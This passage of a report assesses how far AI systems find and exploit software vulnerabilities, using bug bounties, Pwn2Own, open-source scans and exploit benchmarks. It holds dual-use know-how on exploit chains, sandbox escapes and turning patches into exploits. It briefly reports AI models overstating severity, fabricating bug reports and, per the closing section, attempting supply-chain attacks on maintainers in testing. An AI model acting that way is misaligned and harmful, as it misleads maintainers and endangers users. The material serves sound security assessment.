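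XBOW's system searched for flaws mostly on its own, though the company calls it fully autonomous. Staff and language models reviewed the bug bounty programmes' rules to work out which sites it was allowed to attack, and one programme removed XBOW under its ban on automatic scanners. CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* reports that engineers adjusted the system if a task took more than 100 attempts.

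People also read every report before XBOW sent it, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required. Automatic checks had already filtered the findings. For example, if the system reported a way to make a website run an attacker's script, a separate browser visited the page to see whether the script ran. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work at XBOW, warning people not to trust language models "when they tell you there's a vulnerability". XBOW's founder put the rate of false findings at 0 to 10%, depending on the type of flaw. XBOW hasn't published how many reports its staff stopped or corrected, so it's hard to know how the system would have ranked without their review.

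The ranking rewards quantity, so an automated system that runs continuously can climb a long way by reporting modest flaws. HackerOne's *Reputation* explains that a hunter gains 7 points for a valid report and between 10 and 50 more for a bounty, depending on how it compares with that programme's usual payment. Ten valid reports with the smallest bounties therefore earn 170 points, while one with the largest earns 57. A report marked "informative" does not lower the hunter's score.

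XBOW seems to have done roughly that. Companies rated 54 of its reports from the previous 90 days as critical and 242 as high severity, but most were medium. HackerOne's co-founder, Michiel Prins, told CyberScoop that such tools excelled in volume but not yet in business impact. They were good at finding flaws that a computer can confirm but weak at finding those that depend on what a business intended, such as a web shop letting a customer claim the same refund twice, which causes no crash. HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* describes how the platform soon began listing companies and AI-powered groups separately from individuals. XBOW was spending more on running its system than it earned in bounties.

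Those judgements are from 2025, and the economics may have changed since. Reports have become easy to produce. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty programme after a surge in automated submissions. Keverenge (2026) notes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google considered many of them invalid. XBOW used automatic checks and human readers to prevent invalid reports.

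### Pwn2Own in 2026

The exploit contest Pwn2Own is harder to flood because entrants must demonstrate a working attack on a real product in front of the organisers, the Zero Day Initiative. Its Berlin event in May 2026 ran out of slots for the first time in 19 years, according to Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026). Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026) reports a 450% rise in vulnerability submissions to the Zero Day Initiative and attributes it to AI. The organisers turned away researchers who had working attacks.

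The official winners were still people. Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, credits entrants with 47 previously unknown flaws and names the human team DEVCORE as the overall winner. Gibson (2026), in *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*, reports that entrants found 98 at the next event, in Ireland in October. The events had different targets, so the totals don't show that ability doubled. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026) lists only named researchers, teams and companies for the opening day, and no AI system competing in its own right.

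The entrants may still have used AI. The schedule lists entrants and their targets but not their tools, and a team could use a model to find a flaw and then demonstrate the attack themselves. AI products were also among the targets, including OpenAI's coding agent Codex, so a headline about AI at Pwn2Own may well be about a hacked AI product. The 2026 contests therefore provide good evidence that closed products such as Google's Pixel 10 phone still have exploitable flaws, but very little evidence about whether an AI system can find and exploit them alone.

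### Planted flaws and closed products

Planted flaws make it possible to measure how many a search misses, because the total is known. The AIxCC finalists missed nine of 63. Nobody can calculate a similar figure for real software, because the number of flaws left in it is unknown.

Zhang and colleagues found that the organisers deliberately filled three of the C projects mostly with flaws that plain fuzzing could find, in order to test patching. An 86% success rate on such a set doesn't imply that a system would find 86% of the flaws in a company's software. But the systems can clearly find more than planted flaws, since every finalist also found at least one real flaw during the contest. Zhang and colleagues count 25 of these, while DARPA counts 18.

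AI systems have even less help with closed software than with open software. In AIxCC, they had the source code, instructions for compiling it, and a harness pointing to the code to test. Five of the final's challenges had no harness, and the organisers left them out of the scoring. Someone attacking Marlow Pumps might face a remote-access gateway whose maker publishes none of this. They could still benefit from vulnerability searches of open-source code, since commercial products often contain open-source components.

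XBOW's results are more direct evidence, because the system worked on live products without their source code. It found a previously unknown flaw in GlobalProtect, a widely used remote-access product from Palo Alto Networks, that affected more than 2,000 machines. But XBOW concentrated on web applications and on types of flaw that it could check automatically, and it could choose among thousands of targets, whereas an intruder who wants Marlow's drawings has to get into Marlow's network. An intruder who finds only an input that crashes the gateway can disrupt the work of staff at home but is still outside the network.

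## Vulnerabilities AI has found in real open-source software

In October 2024, an AI agent at Google found a flaw in the database engine SQLite that its developers didn't know about. Google Project Zero (2024), the company's vulnerability research team, believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. Two years later, Anthropic had a list of almost 38,000 suspected flaws in open-source projects, and outside reviewers had checked about a sixth of them.

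### How Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite

Project Zero and Google DeepMind built the agent, Big Sleep, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro in this case. The team picked SQLite because Team Atlanta's system had found a less serious flaw in it during AIxCC.

People narrowed the search before the agent started. They collected recent changes to SQLite's code and discarded the trivial ones by hand. They gave Big Sleep a change and the developers' description of it, and asked it to look for related problems that might still be in the code. Researchers call this variant analysis, and it works because programmers who make a mistake in one place have often made a similar one elsewhere.

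The change affected how SQLite handles search conditions on virtual tables, which look like ordinary tables but get their contents from code. Big Sleep guessed that the surrounding code would mishandle some of these conditions. It tried to check this by adapting a test that came with the change, but the test needed an extension that its copy of SQLite lacked. So it looked for virtual tables that its copy did have, chose one that generates a series of numbers, and wrote a query that crashed the program.

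The crash happened in a function that uses a column's number to choose a slot in a short list. SQLite uses −1 as a special number for a row's built-in ID, and the function didn't allow for that. As a result, SQLite could overwrite memory before the start of the list, which an attacker could probably exploit.

Big Sleep's theory was vague until the crash, and the flaw was only loosely related to the change Big Sleep started from. Big Sleep then used the crash report to trace the problem to the −1 and wrote a short query that triggered the flaw. Google reported the flaw, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it appeared in an official release.

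The researchers then ran a fuzzer for 150 hours of processor time without finding the same flaw. They still thought a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective as their agent. They described one successful run without saying how many others had found nothing, so the case shows that the method could work but not how often it did.

### From one flaw to thousands

The table shows how much larger these searches became. Two of them covered curl, a data-transfer tool with more than 20 billion installations, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026).

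| Search | Flaws claimed | Confirmed or fixed by maintainers | Severity | Human share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep on SQLite, 2024 | 1 | 1 | Probably exploitable | Staff chose the code changes to start from |
| AISLE on OpenSSL, September 2025 to April 2026 | 20 | 20 | At least one moderate | OpenSSL's developers wrote some fixes and accepted others from AISLE |
| Mythos Preview on Firefox 150, 2026 | 271 | 271 | Not given | Mozilla ran the tests and fixed the flaws |
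| AISLE on curl, August 2026 | 29 | 6 | All low | curl's team assessed the reports |
| Anthropic's open-source scans, to 2 November 2026 | 37,966 | 629 | Mixed | Security firms reviewed 6,376 |
| Anthropic's scanner on curl, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | All low | curl's team assessed the reports |

Google's agent kept finding flaws after 2024. The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025) describes another in SQLite, this time in versions already in use.

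The start-up AISLE concentrated on OpenSSL, a library that encrypts a large share of the world's communications. Thousands of researchers had already examined its code. In *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, Fort credits the company's system with finding three of the four flaws OpenSSL announced in September 2025, all 12 in January 2026 and five of the seven in April. AISLE also wrote fixes for half of the flaws it found.

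OpenSSL's records broadly support this, but AISLE did not find every flaw alone. For one of the January flaws, OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits two AISLE researchers and someone from another company. AISLE calls its system autonomous, but that leaves open how much its staff filtered the results before OpenSSL saw them.

Anthropic launched a much broader search, Project Glasswing, in April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. About 150 more organisations were due to join from June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding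 Project Glasswing* (2026).

Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. This is good evidence that Mythos Preview found many flaws that earlier searches had missed. It's weaker evidence that the model is ten times better, because Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

Outsiders can't check most of what the partners found. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own software quietly, so outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard for that part. Claude models search open-source code for suspected flaws. One of six security firms then tries to reproduce each flaw, judges its severity and writes a report for the maintainers. Anthropic also sends some findings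 directly to maintainers without this check, in some cases because the maintainers ask for everything. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone out this way.

One of the serious flaws was in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, so an attacker could have set up a convincing copy of a bank's site.

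### What curl's maintainers received

Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, has documented how vulnerability reports made with AI changed from a nuisance into a serious workload. An early example in his slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), placed the flaw in a function that didn't exist, described a crash that didn't happen and included made-up output from a debugging tool. Fake reports like this still took up the maintainers' time, and curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026.

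Stenberg noted in his newsletter *Daniel's week* (13 December 2025) that all three curl vulnerabilities then awaiting publication had been found with AI-powered tools. In *ignore the slop* (October 2026), he wrote that fake reports had practically disappeared since spring. In the few months before that post, curl had received hundreds of reports, all of which involved AI to some extent.

Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability in curl at first, Stenberg reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). People then searched the code again in a community effort. The June update fixed 18 flaws, a record for curl, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. Four were of medium severity and 14 were low, and one had been in the code for 25 years.

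In August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos couldn't find any more flaws and that OpenAI's scanning tool, Codex Security, listed none. AISLE sent its 29 reports over the following days. In October, Stenberg announced that the next release would fix another 22 flaws, including curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023, which an Anthropic researcher had found with the company's new OSS Scanner. A strong model's failure to find flaws is therefore weak evidence that the code is safe.

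Projects can ask OSS Scanner to search their code, but they have to check the results themselves. curl signed up in late October, and on 5 November it received an automated email announcing 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs with no real effect on security.
- 3 were not bugs at all.
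- 1 had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Stenberg thought the reports were high in quality but classified far too many bugs as vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of the reports curl had received earlier in the year. Part of the difference may be because curl had recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability. Several AI searches had also already covered the code, so the easier and more serious flaws were probably gone. The 11% vulnerability rate in this batch is therefore not a reliable estimate for Anthropic's findings in other projects.

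### How to read a count

Anthropic's figure of 37,966 counts candidates, which *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities that Claude produced, before anyone has checked them.

The security firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but they prioritised the ones that looked most serious, so the rate may be different for the rest. "Confirmed" also covers flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. For curl, the rate depends heavily on the definition. Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) pointed to a real problem, which is close to Anthropic's figure, but the maintainers considered only 11% of the 45 to be vulnerabilities.

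Duplicate reports are common because many people run similar tools on the same code and one tool can report the same bug twice. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unchecked reports by early October. A month later, the dashboard showed 3,225, because Anthropic had stopped counting the many reports it found to be duplicates of its other findings, along with some that it withdrew.

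Models also overstate how serious flaws are. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 were real but only 1,094 were high or critical, so they downgraded about 31% of the real ones. Maintainers may lower a rating further. For example, curl's team lowered one of OSS Scanner's findings from medium to low.

Some real flaws are useless to an intruder because no attacker can reach them. Suppose a program crashes when its settings file contains a line of 10,000 characters, but only an administrator can edit that file. The bug is worth fixing, but anyone able to trigger it already controls the machine. Stenberg notes that AI tools tend to find problems that no user has run into. Even curl's high-severity flaw could be exploited only if the victim uploaded data to a malicious server and several other conditions held.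 The maintainers thought an attempted attack would most likely just cause a crash.

Flaws that an outsider can reach matter much more for intrusion. Anthropic's dashboard lists one in Rocket.Chat, a messaging system that organisations can run themselves, that let an attacker bypass the login and gain administrator permissions. It also lists a flaw in libass, a library that displays subtitles, that an attacker can trigger only with a malformed subtitle file. If Marlow Pumps had a Rocket.Chat server on the internet, an intruder might get in through the first flaw. To use the second, the intruder would have to get someone at Marlow to open the file.

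The security company VulnCheck criticized these numbers in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026 by early November, and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. One was a critical flaw in the publishing platform Ghost that let anyone read a site's database without logging in.

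VulnCheck is right that the confirmed count is tiny compared with 37,966, and right to question what the 94.2% means. But some of its criticisms go too far:

- It says that only 217 flaws have been fixed, which is the number marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. The dashboard's total is 629, and VulnCheck's own count of 442 CVEs also suggests that 217 is too low.
- It treats about 1,650 duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws first. Anthropic's ledger uses "duplicate" for two of its own findings that turned out to be the same bug.
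- It takes the lack of exploitation as evidence that the flaws are of little use to attackers. Anthropic reports flaws privately so that maintainers can fix them before attackers learn about them, so low exploitation could also mean that this is working.

### Small models and the choice of where to look

Less capable models can also recognise a flaw in code they are shown. A small model may well notice the problem in the SQLite function if it is shown that function and told that a column number can be −1. Some people conclude that Mythos Preview's discoveries are weaker evidence of its ability than Anthropic suggests, because cheaper models can find some of the same flaws.

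The counterargument is that choosing which code to examine is the hard part. Suppose a project has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a serious flaw. A small model correctly flags nine of the ten but also flags 5% of the sound functions. If you show it only the ten flawed functions, it scores 90%. If you run it on the whole project, it flags about 500 sound functions along with the nine flawed ones, so fewer than 2% of its warnings are correct. At two hours per warning, an expert would need about 1,000 hours to check them all.

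This reply is strongest when a person has to check each warning. If a computer can check them, for example by running an input and detecting whether the program crashes, false alarms take up machine time instead of an expert's time. Automatic checking works well for memory flaws like the one in SQLite. It works less well for flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a library accepting a forged certificate, because checking them requires knowing what the program should have done.

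Big Sleep partly supports both sides. Its model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, is far weaker than the best models of 2026 and still found a real flaw, but people had given it a promising place to start. The team said they chose variant analysis because it suited the models of the time better than an open-ended search. Mythos Preview's advantage is clearest in searches across more than 1,000 projects, where nobody could point it to each flaw.

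AISLE makes a related argument, which it calls "system over model", that a specialised system can compete with those of the leading AI companies, whoever built the underlying model. Its best evidence comes from curl, where it found six vulnerabilities just after Mythos and Codex Security had found none. Stenberg had published the Mythos and Codex Security results beforehand, and curl's team decided which findings counted as vulnerabilities. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, said he was seeing the same pattern there.

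The result is further evidence that the scaffold matters, but it doesn't show that small models are enough, because Fort doesn't say which models AISLE's system used. The order of the searches also favoured AISLE. curl's maintainers had already fixed what Mythos found, so any flaw still in the code was one that Mythos had missed. If AISLE had searched first, Mythos might have found flaws that AISLE had missed.

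### Whether fixes keep up

Martin reports that the NCSC's Richard Horne cited more than a thousand Linux kernel patches in one month and major technology companies fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. Horne presented these figures as a sign of how quickly AI helps people find and fix flaws, but he didn't say how many of the kernel flaws AI had found or how serious they were.

Companies that own their code have an advantage in fixing it. In three weeks, customers of a commercial Anthropic tool used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own software. Open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers, who may have to understand a stranger's report before they can start. Larger companies also fix some open-source vulnerabilities. *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) describes one such effort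 by Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary.

Anthropic is reporting flaws in the projects it scans faster than they are being patched. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, records that by 22 May the company had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629. The share with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Between those dates, Anthropic reported between six and seven flaws for every one it saw patched. These figures probably overstate the backlog somewhat, because Anthropic can miss fixes that maintainers make without announcing them.

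Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported. If the average covers only those 75, it leaves out the flaws that were taking longest.

Human checking causes delays even before a report goes out. In October, Anthropic acknowledged in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it didn't have enough people to validate its findings. OSS Scanner avoids this shortage by passing validation to maintainers who volunteer for it. But some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

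Stenberg says that each report takes hours or days to assess, while the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. At four hours each, the 45 reports that reached curl in one email would take a full-time maintainer more than a month, but the team dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems in under two weeks. The maintainers then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July to recover, and several other projects did the same. Stenberg called the pause possibly their best decision in a long while.

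In late October, curl began handling reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more people could help. The maintainers accepted the risk that attackers would read these reports before a fix was available because they could no longer manage the volume in private. Stenberg has said that curl may leave OSS Scanner if its findings remain so minor.

Even a finished patch protects only the people who install it. The NCSC reports that state-linked hackers often get in through flaws for which a patch already exists. More discoveries also mean more patches to install. A recent release from Palo Alto Networks, which makes security products, contained over five times as many as usual. If Marlow's IT department takes a fortnight to test and install an update, an intruder has that time to compare the old code with the new and work out what the patch fixed.

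## Turning vulnerabilities into working exploits

An intruder who has worked out what a patch fixed can often crash an unpatched copy of the program. But to get into Marlow's network, the intruder has to make the program carry out their instructions.

### Why a crash is not yet an attack

A crash caused by a memory flaw proves that someone can damage a program's memory, but not that they can control what the program does next. The program is like a cook who follows a recipe book to the letter. If you scribble on a random page, the cook will probably get stuck. To make the cook prepare a dish of your choice, you have to know which page comes next and write a readable recipe on it.

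*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes exploitation as a series of gains. An attacker might at first be able to overwrite only a few bytes, then use that to read and change memory at will, and finally run their own code.

Modern systems have protections against each of these gains. Memory randomisation loads a program's code and data at different addresses each time it starts. If there are 65,536 possible positions and a wrong guess crashes the program, an attacker who guesses will nearly always fail, so they may need a separate flaw that reveals the addresses. A sandbox confines risky code, such as the code in a web page, so that it can't open the user's files. An attacker who takes control inside the sandbox still needs a way out.

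A complete attack on a browser may need one flaw to reveal the memory layout, another to take control and a third to escape the sandbox, though sometimes one flaw is enough for two of these steps. Chaining flaws makes the attack harder to build and easier to stop, since fixing any one of them can block it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days* reports that Claude Mythos Preview built chains of several flaws to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

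Many flaws in web applications require none of this. If a website forgets to check a password, an attacker can just walk in.

### Benchmarks of known flaws

*CVE-Bench* (2025) tests that easier kind of target. It contains 40 critical flaws in web applications, which agents attack in isolated copies. Some agents get a description of the flaw, while others have to find it themselves. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists published CVE-Bench results. In March 2025, success rates ranged from 7% to 12.5%, depending on the set-up. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%.

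That 90% comes from the benchmark's first version and apparently covers only 34 of the 40 tasks. A later audit found problems with how that version judged success, and the benchmark's maintainers have since changed the criteria. The exact score is therefore doubtful, but these problems are unlikely to explain most of such a large rise.

*CyberGym* (2025) is much larger, with 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. In its main task, the agent gets the code and a description of the flaw and must produce an input that triggers it. GPT-4.1 had an early success rate of 9.36%, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. It scored 3.45% with the least information and 17.12% with the most, so a CyberGym score means little unless you know which version of the task was used. By August 2026, the leaderboard for the main task listed the open-weight model GLM-5.1 at 68.7%. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026),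 has 920 flaws and asks agents to find, trigger and patch them.

Crashing a program by triggering a flaw doesn't give an attacker control of it. ExploitGym tests whether an AI agent can get from the crash to a working exploit. It includes 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code) and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). For each flaw, the agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. To succeed, it has to run code with privileges it shouldn't have and recover a hidden flag. Another AI agent then checks that it used the assigned flaw.

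Each model had one attempt of up to two hours at each task, with its safeguards off. Wang and colleagues then turned on standard protections, such as memory randomisation, and had each model retry the tasks it had solved.

| Model | Solved without protections | Still solved with protections |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
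| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

A model can be much better at triggering flaws than at exploiting them. GLM-5.1 scored 68.7% on CyberGym, which tests triggering, but exploited only four of ExploitGym's 520 flaws in ordinary programs, even though most of those 520 came from CyberGym's collection. It declined 23 ExploitGym tasks on safety grounds, far too few to explain the difference.

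Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, or 17% of the benchmark. Some of the others may be impossible to exploit, so its success rate on exploitable flaws may be higher. It also captured 69 flags through flaws other than the assigned one. The benchmark doesn't count these as successes, but a real attacker could use any flaw that worked.

Mythos Preview would have scored higher with more time. In six-hour runs, it kept finding new exploits well after the second hour, while Opus 4.6 stopped improving within 30 minutes. Opus 4.7 did worse than Opus 4.6, partly because it often classified a flaw as unexploitable early on and stopped working on it. GPT-5.5 cost an average of about $35 per task, or roughly $260 per working exploit including failed attempts.

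In spring 2026, the protections still stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 82% of GPT-5.5's. But Opus 4.6, released in February, had no successes against them, and within a few months the best model had 45.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail where models get stuck. It reports tests of Anthropic's models on ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd that splits exploitation into 16 abilities and checks each separately. The benchmark uses 41 known flaws in V8, which has its own sandbox. Every model could trigger flaws, but among Anthropic's models only Opus 4.6 and later ones made progress inside the sandbox. Only Mythos Preview could reliably escape it, and it gained full control of the V8 process in 21 of the 41 cases. The next best entry on the leaderboard, which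 used a private scaffold, did so in two.

An attacker who fully controlled that process would control only one browser tab, and would still have to get past the browser's outer protections to reach the rest of the computer.

### From patch to exploit

An N-day is a publicly known flaw, which attackers can use against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Until recently, working backwards from a fix to an exploit was slow and required specialist skills. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a serious 2023 flaw, took about two weeks.

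They also cite the 2017 WannaCry attack, which came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. That interval is a poor measure of how long the exploit took to develop, because the attackers used an exploit that the US National Security Agency had built before the patch existed.

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave models 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview turned eight of them into working exploits, and Opus 4.8 turned two. Mythos Preview's first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. If it had started when Mozilla published the first fix, it would have had an exploit about 18 days before users could install the update.

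The researchers then tested the models on 21 fixes for the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws and turned eight into exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. The eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. No other model produced such an exploit. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those.

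Xiao and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that one person can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. The 21 Windows flaws came from two months of patches, and the model failed on 13 of them. The Firefox test also ran on the JavaScript engine alone, so the exploits didn't have to get through the rest of the browser's defences. The speed is still remarkable, given that a typical automatic rollout of Windows updates takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's machines and doesn't force restarts until day 11.

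*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test on the whole of Firefox. Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model released in August, the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. For each of six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model built a web page that could steal a file from a visitor's computer. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The fastest took 12 hours, out of a maximum of 48.

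In one attempt, GLM 5.3 used an upcoming fix to gain the ability to read and change memory inside Firefox. The browser's other protections still stopped it from opening the file, so it had to add several more stages to the attack. The attacks on the most recent versions all used a separate, unpublished flaw to get past those protections. Epoch AI reported that flaw, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder.

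The $1,000 excludes most of the setup costs. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. It spent about another $100,000 on Chrome without success. The results therefore show that some widely used, well-maintained software is exposed to a model anyone can download, but not that all such software is.

Publishing a fix can expose a vulnerability before users receive the update. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a test in which the model had to escape from a sandbox for running code. The model found a fix that developers had added to the public code 55 minutes before the test began. Five hours after the fix appeared, the model had a working exploit. The fix reached users four days later.

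A model can sometimes build an exploit without seeing the fix. Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains the web library cohttp, told his agent roughly which part of the code to look at. KIberblick's *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (2026) reports that the agent built a working exploit in under a minute. About ten minutes after Madhavapeddy published the fix, his web server received requests that matched the flaw. They might have come from an attacker who had read the fix, or from automated scanners, which constantly try similar requests on public websites. Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's conclusion that open-source projects need to change how they handle security problems, since a rumour of a flaw may now be enough to produce an exploit.

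Attackers are pursuing the same shortcut. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes an AI framework built for this purpose. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a real campaign that began on 31 August, in which agents running a cheap open-weight model wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier. The agents went from an empty workspace to the first break-in in under four hours.

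Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were already known to exploit. An attacker who builds an exploit in two days instead of a month would have 85 days to use it against the median organisation, rather than about 57.

### FrontierCyber

A model that starts from a fix already knows that a flaw exists and roughly where it is. Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark mostly removes that help. It uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, including databases, browsers, phones and routers, with no planted flaws or suggested routes of attack. Some challenges use older versions with known flaws, so a success doesn't always mean the model discovered a new one.

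Each challenge in Irregular's *FrontierCyber* fixes a target, a goal and a starting position. For example, the agent might begin as an ordinary app on a real phone, with no special permissions, and have to obtain a file from the Downloads folder. It proves success by recovering a hidden flag that it can get only by achieving the goal. Irregular also looks for partial progress. For instance, Irregular might install a uniquely named app on a phone. If that name appears in the reasoning of a model that should have access only to the browser, the model has probably found a way to see more than it should.

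Irregular tested two OpenAI models on the same version of the benchmark:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Scores should be compared only within one version of the challenge set because the targets keep changing. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or just under 10%, in an earlier assessment and 15% in a later one. The increase doesn't show that the model improved, because Irregular had changed the set of challenges and some flaws may have become public in the meantime.

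Oddly, both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol's success rate rose slightly at each step from Easy to Hard. Irregular has to predict difficulty before anyone knows of a solution, from clues such as the target's complexity, how closely people have already examined it and how many steps an attack is likely to need. A target can look hard on all of these measures and still contain one overlooked mistake that makes it easy. Chance may also play a part. If each band had 60 challenges, a nine-percentage-point gap between Medium and Hard wouldn't be surprising even if they were equally difficult.

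The labels are therefore a rough guide, and the overall rise from 34 to 86 is more informative than the result in any one band. The Elite result is also uncertain because it rests on few challenges. Sol solved 34 challenges but no more than about 17% of any band, which implies that at most about 30 were Elite. A model with a 5% chance of solving each of 30 independent challenges would fail all of them about one time in five.

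Irregular describes three of Astra's discoveries in general terms, because the flaws may still be present in systems people use:

- **A database.** Astra found a memory flaw in a widely used open-source database and exploited it to run commands with the database server's privileges. The flaw affected several versions, including the latest. An attacker would need to be able to reach the server over a network.
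- **A browser.** It found a memory flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and ran its own code inside the affected process. Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox for this challenge, so an attack on an ordinary user would need another flaw to escape it.
- **A phone.** On an up-to-date device, it found that an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them.

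The database flaw would be the most useful to an intruder at Marlow Pumps. From the accounts laptop, they could use it to take over a database server that the laptop can reach. The browser flaw has to be combined with other flaws, and the phone flaw works only if the victim has installed a malicious app and let it read their messages.

OpenAI worked with Irregular on the assessment, and Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) notes that Irregular works closely with several leading AI companies. That gives Irregular access that other testers may lack, but also a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it tests. Hidden flags leave little room for favouritism in scoring, but it could more easily affect the choice of challenges and the wording of the conclusions. Irregular says it is reporting the flaws to the affected companies, so outsiders may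 eventually check some of the discoveries.

### What counts as "fully hardened"

Irregular concludes that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", but its assessment doesn't define "fully hardened". The term must mean more than fully patched, since the phone was up to date and the database flaw was in the latest version. It most likely means a target with every layer of protection in place, such as a browser with its sandbox on, or the targets in the Elite band.

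OpenAI's own expert-led tests of the same model had a different result. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra took 29 hours to exploit a browser. The investigators then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, and Astra adapted its exploit to that release in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it found previously unknown flaws in an operating system and exploited a hardened kernel within 12 hours.

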